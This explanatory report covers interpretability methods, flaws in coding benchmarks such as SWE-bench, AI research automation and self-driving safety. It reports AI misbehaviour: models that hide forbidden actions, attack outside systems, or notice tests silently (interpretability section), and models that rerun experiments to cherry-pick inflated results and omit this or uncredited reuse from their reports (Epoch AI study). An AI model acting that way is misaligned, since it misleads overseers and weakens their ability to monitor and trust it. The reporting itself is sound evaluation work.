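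The team tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. The strategies relied on different amounts of understanding of the networks, and more understanding allowed shorter proofs. Shorter proofs usually gave weaker bounds, because a short proof has to assume the worst case for everything it leaves out.

Researchers can also use the method to test an explanation of a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes turning the explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation leaves out something important, the guaranteed accuracy is low, even if people find the explanation convincing.

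The main obstacle to using the method on larger networks was what the researchers call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the small differences have no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose an explanation covers 100 calculations and each is off by 0.01, up or down. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1. A proof can't assume they cancel, so it has to allow for a total error of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost always be right, but the proof will fail. In a deeper network, each layer also passes its errors on to the next.

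The networks had a single layer and lacked two components that ordinary language models have. The researchers also made little progress in shortening the part of the proof about copying. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of how the errors typically behave. That might work on larger models, but it would no longer give a guaranteed bound.

### Training a network in separate parts

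Instead of looking for parts in a finished network, developers can try to create them during training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by controlling which weights learn from which data. It multiplies the usual change to each weight by a mask m, roughly as follows:

w becomes w − η × m × ∂L/∂w

The mask is usually 0 or 1 and depends on the training example and the weight's place in the network. A developer could set it so that training on bank account numbers changes only a reserved block of neurons, then delete the block and test what the reader can still do. This is close to the deliberate teaching Leahy and Alfour wanted, and it doesn't require starting from an empty model.

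In one experiment with handwritten digits, researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of a network's internal code and 5 to 9 to the other half. A second network that saw only one half could redraw the digits routed to that half but not the others. The researchers also applied the method to language models, reserving some neurons for text about viruses and then removing those neurons.

The mask controls where the network learns, but it doesn't stop the rest of the network from using what the reserved block computes. If the part that reads amounts comes to rely on the bank account block to recognise digits, deleting the block damages both abilities. An unlabelled bank account number can also change weights anywhere in the network.

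In late 2025 Igor Shilov and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, used a later version of the method, which handles bad labels better, to remove biology from a small language model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, it gave a better trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping other subjects than leaving the biology articles out of training. Relearning biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. Removing biology still had some effect on the model's knowledge of other subjects.

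*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), keeps the parts more separate. It is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which of them handle each token. Organisations that don't want to share their data each train an expert locally, alongside a frozen copy of a public model. Ai2 then combines the experts without training them together. The largest version, with 37 billion parameters, scored 41% better on average, in relative terms, than the public model alone across 31 benchmarks. It also did better than a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on the combined data with the same amount of computation.

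If an organisation withdraws, Ai2 can delete its expert, and the remaining experts' weights are the same as if that data had never existed. This is a much firmer result than switching off neurons, which other abilities may depend on. However, it separates sources of data, not abilities. If one bank's invoices taught an expert to read account numbers, another bank's expert may have learned the same thing. Deleting an expert also changes the output wherever the router would have used it, so a company would have to test the combined model again.

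In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, to try to leave few enough connections for a person to understand. They gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a quoted string in Python with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it good at the task. The remaining part, which they call a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit for the same task in an ordinary model with a similar loss.

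With the quotation circuit, the researchers both located an ability and explained it. The circuit is small. Some neurons detect a quotation mark and its type, and the attention mechanism later attends to that mark and copies its type.

They also deleted only the circuits from each network, and the models became much worse at the tasks, which shows that the circuits are necessary. To show that the circuits are also separate, the researchers would have to check that other abilities survive the deletion, because in ordinary networks, at least, the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

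*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in an ordinary model with 70 million parameters. Weights of zero need no explanation, so people can account for a large part of a sparse model one weight at a time.

OpenAI's researchers estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability. To get around this, they also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with "bridges" that convert the internal numbers of one into those of the other. Researchers could then study the sparse model, which is easier to read, to learn about the ordinary one, but only as far as the conversion is accurate.

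### Are ordinary networks already made of parts?

For years, most researchers thought that ordinary networks stored unrelated concepts in the same neurons. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks do this because they have too few neurons to store each concept separately. If that were right, researchers would first have to separate the concepts, typically by training a second model, and any errors in that model would affect what they learned about the original network.

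In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense in the image model that provided much of that evidence. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them did.

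Neurons in language models also look much easier to interpret than they did. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly downloadable Chinese model, now suggests that about 90% have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things had started with one of them and expanded to the others. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

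Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. The essay also doesn't show that abilities are separate. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even if only 2% were unexplained, that would be more than 30,000. Reading an invoice would use many neurons together, so the ability could be hard to follow even if each neuron were understood, just as a large program can be hard to follow even if every line is clear.

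*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports a related Goodfire result on how many neurons a model uses. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity raised the loss by 2.9%. For Chinchilla, a rise of that size would more than cancel the improvement it could gain from four times as much training computation. The weak activity could support rare abilities that someone checking a model would particularly want to know about. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of them to carry over.

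### Translating internal activity into text

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have become less interested in explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) says that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly, with measurable results. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had mainly aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact, but now favours work that could improve safety at once or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

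Besides the difficulty of fully explaining a model's mechanisms, Lindsey gives reasons that have more to do with the models' behaviour. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer. This is becoming less reliable, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has real incidents to investigate, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Knowing what a model was representing internally at the time helps investigators find out why it acted as it did.

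The team has had more success translating that internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together:

1. The researchers record the list of numbers that the original model produces at some point in its work.
2. One copy turns the numbers into a short written description.
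3. The other copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
4. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some of the descriptions indicated that Claude had recognised it was being tested without saying so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed these findings with other methods. In a separate experiment, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

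Training rewards a description for helping the second copy reconstruct the numbers, not directly for being true, and a partly false description might help well enough. For instance, "the supplier's letter looks forged" might lead to nearly the right numbers when the original numbers represented only an unusual typeface. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that any particular description is accurate.

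Such a tool also works on one moment at a time. If it describes the invoice assistant's activity as "this payment is probably fraudulent, but the instructions say to pay", the company can stop the payment and have a clerk look at it. If a month of descriptions contains nothing suspicious, the company learns something about that month, but can't set a limit on what the assistant might do in the next one. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools, though Lindsey's team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

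## Do benchmark gains show real gains in capability?

Suppose this year's model reads 970 of a company's 1,000 old invoices correctly, and next year's reads 990. The developer might claim that its models have improved at reading invoices, that the new one is better than a rival that scored 985, or that the company can now let it pay bills without a clerk. These claims need different evidence. If the answer key has some errors, the test can still show that models have improved over several years, but it may rank two close rivals in the wrong order. Even a perfect test of reading is weak evidence that the model can pay bills without a clerk, because that job involves more than reading invoices.

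### From an ability to a claim

Nobody can observe an ability directly, so benchmark designers pick tasks that need it and score the answers. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have the same problem when they study things like personality.

Something can go wrong at every step. For the invoice test, it might be this:

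| Step | In the invoice test | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Reading invoices correctly | Nobody has decided whether this includes noticing a duplicate |
| Task | Give the total on 1,000 old invoices | Nearly all of them have tidy layouts |
| Score | Share of totals that exactly match the clerk's entry | "1.250,00" counts as wrong because the clerk typed "1,250.00" |
| Claim | The assistant can handle the company's bills | The job also includes disputes and credit notes |

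The strict matching makes the model look worse than it is, and the tidy layouts make it look better.

A team led from Oxford examined how carefully researchers take these steps. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model narrowed these to 522. The team's 29 expert reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They found that:

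- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness";
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks;
- 12.3% took their tasks only from data that was easy to obtain, and only 17.1% used any random sampling;
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

The choice of tasks can limit what a benchmark score means. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

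These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A paper can also describe a good benchmark badly. The review counts every benchmark equally, although developers pay attention to only a few. Engineers have examined hundreds of problems one at a time in SWE-bench, which is one of those few.

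### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before the problem was solved, and has to write the fix. It doesn't see the tests that grade its work. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and others check that everything else still works. Its code has to pass all the tests.

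The tests in SWE-bench come from the programmers who made the original fixes. They wrote the tests to check their own solutions, so a different solution can fail even if it is correct. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove problems where this could happen. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. AI developers soon reported scores on it with most major model releases.

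Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the problems caused the slowdown. OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

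In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra work that the description left out. For example, one original fix dealt with three separate reports about a mathematical function, but the benchmark gives the model only one of the reports and tests for all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

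The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited. A strong model kept failing these problems, and such problems are more likely than others to be faulty. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, but OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem, varying its approach over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some fixes or problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the details of one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number.

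Such knowledge can help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly specified in the problem description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it in training, and stopped reporting scores on it. The audit shows that memorization helped, but not how many points it added.

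*Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, is much more favourable. It calls SWE-bench "a reliable proxy" for coding ability and reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Clark thinks errors in the benchmark limit scores at this level, much as in ImageNet, an image test in which about 6% of the labels are wrong or ambiguous.

OpenAI's audit suggests the limit for a fair solver should be lower. If the 93.9% refers to the same 500 problems, the model failed only about 30, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have inferred some hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code and memorized others. Clark's other evidence is harder to dismiss. He writes that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now write code entirely through AI systems. They presumably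 wouldn't do this if the models were only good at reproducing memorized fixes.

### The replacement had similar faults

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because models could recall much less of it. The next day, a programmer who had used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen Pro problems warned that it was much worse than the benchmark it was replacing. Many of its tests hardly checked the requested feature. In one problem, users must be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. Another problem's tests were copied from a version of the project that contained a bug. They check whether 3 is "not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, and the required answer is "false", so a model fails if its code correctly returns "true".

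OpenAI did its own audit of Pro in July, after the best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 problems as possibly broken, and two groups then examined them. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a problem, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since neither group examined problems that the filter had missed.

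OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people trust, because it sells coding models and Anthropic's models had led on SWE-bench Verified for most of the benchmark's history. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and it gained little by admitting after five months that its recommendation had been wrong.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would also publish audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of the problems. The second score seems especially useful, because if different models lead on the full set and the cleaner subset, a buyer should go by the cleaner subset.

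### How the errors combine

Unfair tests make a model look worse, while leaked answers make it look better. To see what happens when a benchmark has both faults, suppose that 15% of its tests reject correct fixes. A model can really fix a share *a* of the problems and has memorised the answers to a share *m*, spread evenly over the benchmark. It passes every problem it has memorised, including the unfair ones. Its score is then

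m + (1 − m) × 0.85a

The table gives the result for four imaginary models.

| Model | Can really fix | Has memorised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% | 59.5% |
| B | 70% | 20% | 67.6% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 75.7% |
| D | 80% | 20% | 74.4% |

B's score is close to its real ability only because the two errors almost cancel. C scores 16 points higher than A but programs no better, and it also outscores D, which is better at programming than C.

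A benchmark that understates what models can do in its first year may overstate it in its third. The tests stay equally unfair, but the problems and their solutions spread across the internet, so later models may have memorised more of them. Lenient tests like those in SWE-bench Pro would raise scores further. For 9.4% of Pro's problems, the engineers chose weak tests more often than any other fault.

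### Would the project accept the code?

A fix can pass fair tests even if no project would want it. In March 2026, METR published a study that compared SWE-bench Verified's automatic grades with the judgement of software maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes that had passed the tests. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

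Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR set a human baseline by having them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below their automatic scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

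Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. They rejected others because the changes broke other code or didn't solve the problem. These failures are more serious because the tests had missed them. The later Anthropic models had fewer of these serious failures, and more of their rejections were about style.

The gap looks even larger when the results are expressed as 50% time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR warns that SWE-bench's tasks are too similar in length to give a stable estimate.

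METR found only weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year, but it was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at release. The study is therefore much better evidence that scores overstated how useful the models' code was than that the models had not really improved.

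METR did not claim that this shows a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and could not revise it after a reviewer's comments, whereas a human programmer normally would. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human-written changes. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the gap for current models could be quite different.

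METR checked for good fixes that the tests had rejected and found them for only 1 of 27 problems. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because METR's sample was small and not random, and OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing.

### Estimating abilities from many scores

Combining many benchmarks should help if each has its own faults. For example, if nine coding benchmarks measure the same ability, each with an independent error of about 6 points, the error in their average is about 6/√9, or 2 points. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model a single number, while the three methods that Kearns compares are meant to estimate several abilities at once.

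To justify treating mathematical skill as a separate ability, researchers look for two patterns in benchmark scores. Models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should also do well on others, which psychologists call convergent validity. Mathematics scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores in other subjects, such as geography, which is called discriminant validity. If they don't, the benchmarks may all be measuring a general skill at taking tests.

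Latent factor models come from the study of human intelligence. They assume that

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one model's scores and f is a much shorter list of its underlying abilities. L states how much each benchmark depends on each ability, and e is the error peculiar to each benchmark. A computer works out L and f from the way scores rise and fall together across many models.

Observational scaling laws come from computer science. Here the score on a benchmark is roughly

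b = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·s + α)))

where s is the list of abilities, β is how much each of them matters for that benchmark, and α sets how easy it is. The curve keeps scores between 0 and 1. To find s, researchers use principal component analysis, which looks for the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. This method has no separate error term. If one benchmark has a confusing answer format, the trouble it causes becomes part of the estimated abilities. Within a family of similar models, each ability is also assumed to grow with the logarithm of training computation.

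Kearns's structured capabilities model combines features of both:

f = w log n + ε

y = Lf + e

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how much each ability grows with size, and ε accounts for differences between models of the same size. y is the score after removing the marks a model could get by guessing and straightening the curve. On a test with two possible answers per question, a score of 50% therefore counts as no ability.

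Kearns tried the methods on 4,395 openly downloadable models and 19 sets of reasoning puzzles, such as tracking objects that people swap or detecting sarcasm. He hid each set in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then used the 80% of models that did worst on the hidden set to learn how scores on it depended on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. Developers similarly want a benchmark to show how a better model will do on something new.

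| Method | Average squared error, top 20% of models |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Using abilities clearly helped, but there is only weak evidence that Kearns's model is better than the scaling law. The difference between them wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), and most of it came from one set of puzzles about the order of events in a day. Without that set, their errors would be 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 2.35 for size alone.

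Kearns tested how well latent factor models fit known scores, not how well they predict new ones. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Earlier researchers had treated a similar factor as a kind of general intelligence. Kearns argues that it mostly reflects model size, and in his own version the largest factor accounts for only 41%. However, a version that straightened the curve but left out size gave almost the same result, so straightening the curve probably did more than including size to reduce the dominant factor's share.

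The method would be difficult to apply to today's leading models because their developers rarely publish parameter counts, and the models now get much of their improvement from further training and longer reasoning. Averaging also can't remove an error that the benchmarks share. If a developer trains a model on material that resembles all the popular tests, every score goes up, and so does the estimate of the underlying ability.

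### Mathematics with no answer key

Unsolved problems avoid the worst of these faults, because they have no published answer for a model to have memorised. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Credit for the method is in dispute, but the result is stronger evidence of what AI systems can achieve in mathematics than any benchmark score could have been.

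The following month, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours. That is a small share, but nobody could have read all the manuscripts in a day.

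These results show that the ability is real and extends well beyond any list of test questions. Still, the model made progress on only about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. That rate is excellent for open problems in mathematics, where a proof checker or an expert can pick out the successes, but it would be useless for a job such as paying invoices.

### Inventing a training method

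Epoch AI tested models on a kind of research in which success is harder to recognise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which models had to invent a new way of training AI. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for the two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to have seen it. Each model got 3,000 hours on specialised chips, with no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and analyse the results.

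On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method didn't help.

Both models nevertheless wrote as though they had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better results, and their working notes show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described the purpose of the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Picking the best run inflates the score because results vary by chance. If a score typically varies by 1 point between identical runs, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing,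 and Sol's didn't mention them.

Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of SDPO, but its report didn't acknowledge this. So the models had difficulty implementing a known idea, not just coming up with a new one.

The study covers a single invention, too little to show how models would do across AI research as a whole, and Owen and Bye stress that models a year earlier would have scored far worse. Still, it shows a difference from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and reject a false one. A worthless training method can come with a convincing chart, and Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves.

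### More code, few extra releases

Neither mathematics nor research shows what happens in ordinary work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers as they took up three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. They compared each developer with a similarly active one from a year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely. The combined effects of all three generations were:

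| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Changes proposed to a project | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company that judged AI by lines of code would think its programmers had become 17 times as productive, when the gain measured by releases is 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows the effect:

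output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1 and the amount of code rises to 2.8, output rises to only 1.24. With unlimited code it would reach 1.26. Their full model has several stages, but it also shows that more code adds very little once people can't keep up with it.

The number of new apps has also grown in most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where some of the benefit may be.

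These results suggest that a large gain in one ability can be real and still do little for the final product. They don't show that the models are bad at programming. Reviewing changes, as the maintainers did in METR's study, becomes the bottleneck because someone has to find out which half of the passing changes is good enough.

### Better, better than a rival, and good enough

The claim that models have improved has the strongest support, and the pace may have increased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. This estimate also relies on benchmarks, through the Capabilities Index. But a fault that affects all models about equally distorts a trend less than it distorts any one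 score, and leaked answers cannot explain the new theorems.

Showing that one model is better than another takes more care. The invoice readers with 990 and 985 correct answers read the same 1,000 invoices, so only the invoices on which they disagree can show which is better. Suppose the first model got 12 right that its rival missed, and missed 7 that its rival got right. If the two were equally good, their scores would still differ by at least that much about 36% of the time. Now suppose the new model got 25 right that last year's missed, and missed 5 that last year's got right. If those two were equally good, a gap that large would occur only about three times in 10,000. The same test can therefore give good evidence of progress since last year but poor evidence about which product to buy.

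Whether a model is reliable enough depends on the job. At 99% accuracy, a company with 20,000 invoices a year would make about 200 mistakes, and the old invoices don't show whether these would be small slips or payments to a fraudster. Benchek and colleagues' accounting benchmark comes closer to measuring reliability because it also scores consistency over repeated runs, but another firm's bookkeeping is only a rough guide to how the model would do at this company. Before replacing the clerk, the company would do better to run the assistant on several months of new invoices, with the clerk approving each payment, and add up what the assistant's mistakes would have cost.

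## Self-driving cars, where both approaches have been tried

A car on a freeway covers about 30 metres every second, so its software has to decide at once, whereas a company can hold an invoice for a day while a clerk checks it. Companies have built driving software both from separate parts and as single trained networks. Some cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and their crash records are some of the best evidence on how well such systems work outside a laboratory.

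### From four stages to one network

In a modular self-driving car, four programs run in sequence:

- perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of nearby objects and their positions;
- prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds;
- planning chooses a path and a speed;
- control converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

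Suppose a cyclist is riding towards a parked van. Perception detects her 20 metres ahead, prediction estimates a high chance that she will swing out around the van, planning lowers the speed and control applies the brakes. If the car hits her anyway, engineers can find which stage went wrong. But the planner gets only what the earlier stages pass on. If they pass on only her position and speed, it can't use the fact that she has just glanced over her shoulder.

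An end-to-end system replaces the stages with one network that takes in camera images and outputs steering and speed. Developers train it largely on recordings of people driving, and it can learn to react to the glance even if no one thought of it. After a crash, though, engineers may have no list of detected objects to check.

Tesla switched its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), to this design in 2024, replacing more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code by its own count. Sutton's argument predicts this kind of replacement. Most Tesla owners who use FSD still have to watch the road, but the company also runs driverless taxis. Wayve, a London company, trains a similar network to work in many makes of car. Nissan plans to use Wayve's network to assist drivers from its 2027 financial year, and the drivers will remain responsible.

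Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Its design combines the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts pass each other learned lists of numbers, so that engineers can train it end to end. The model also outputs readable descriptions of objects and road layout, which other software can check while the car is driving.

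In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard AI system monitors every path the main one proposes. Waymo (2026) calls this second system non-negotiable because it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network makes its decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. He was also criticising his competitors' designs.

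Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, keeps more of the older structure. It combines several networks with handwritten rules, and runs its cameras separately from its radar and lidar so that one set can detect what the other misses. Even Tesla has said its network can produce readable information, such as which space around the car is occupied, to help engineers find faults. The companies now seem to differ mainly in how much their safety checks depend on a readable description of the road.

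### How many miles would be enough?

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that driving a car a long way and counting the crashes can't show that it meets the level of safety they think people will demand. All three worked at Mobileye, which Shashua co-founded.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assumes that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that a car has at most one fatal accident per billion hours takes on the order of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. By the rule of three, a 95% confidence bound would take three times as many miles, all without a fatal accident. Any change to the planning software could introduce a new fault, so the count would have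 to start again after each change.

Waymo's driverless record up to June 2026 is less than 1% of 30 billion miles. Much of the difficulty comes from the safety target, because on the same figures, showing that a car is as safe as human drivers would take only about 30 million miles. Even that may be too few, because the US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, well below the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume.

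Restarting the mile count from zero after every change also seems too strict. A new version usually drives much like the old one, so the old miles still provide some evidence, though nobody can say exactly how much.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator can be accurate for one version of the software and wrong for the next, so the billions of virtual miles a computer can drive overnight may not show that a new version is safe. For example, the new version might occasionally make an odd movement that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the old version never did this, nobody had a reason to put the drivers' reaction into the simulator.

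### A provable following distance

Their alternative is to prove that the planner follows a set of rules, which they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules turn the legal duty of care into mathematics:

- don't hit the car in front;
- don't cut in recklessly;
- don't insist on the right of way if another driver won't give it;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

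RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will never cause a crash. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others can do nothing to stop one of them from driving into it. If all road users followed the rules and kept to the assumptions behind them, there would be no crashes.

For the first rule, the safe distance to the car in front is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

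Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, any gap is safe.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during the 0.5 seconds it takes to respond, then brakes at 4 m/s². During the half second, it speeds up to 31 m/s and covers 15.25 metres. It then needs 31²/8, or about 120.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 30²/16, or about 56.3 metres. The safe distance is therefore 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres.

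The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 127 m |
| The rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 19 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 135 m |

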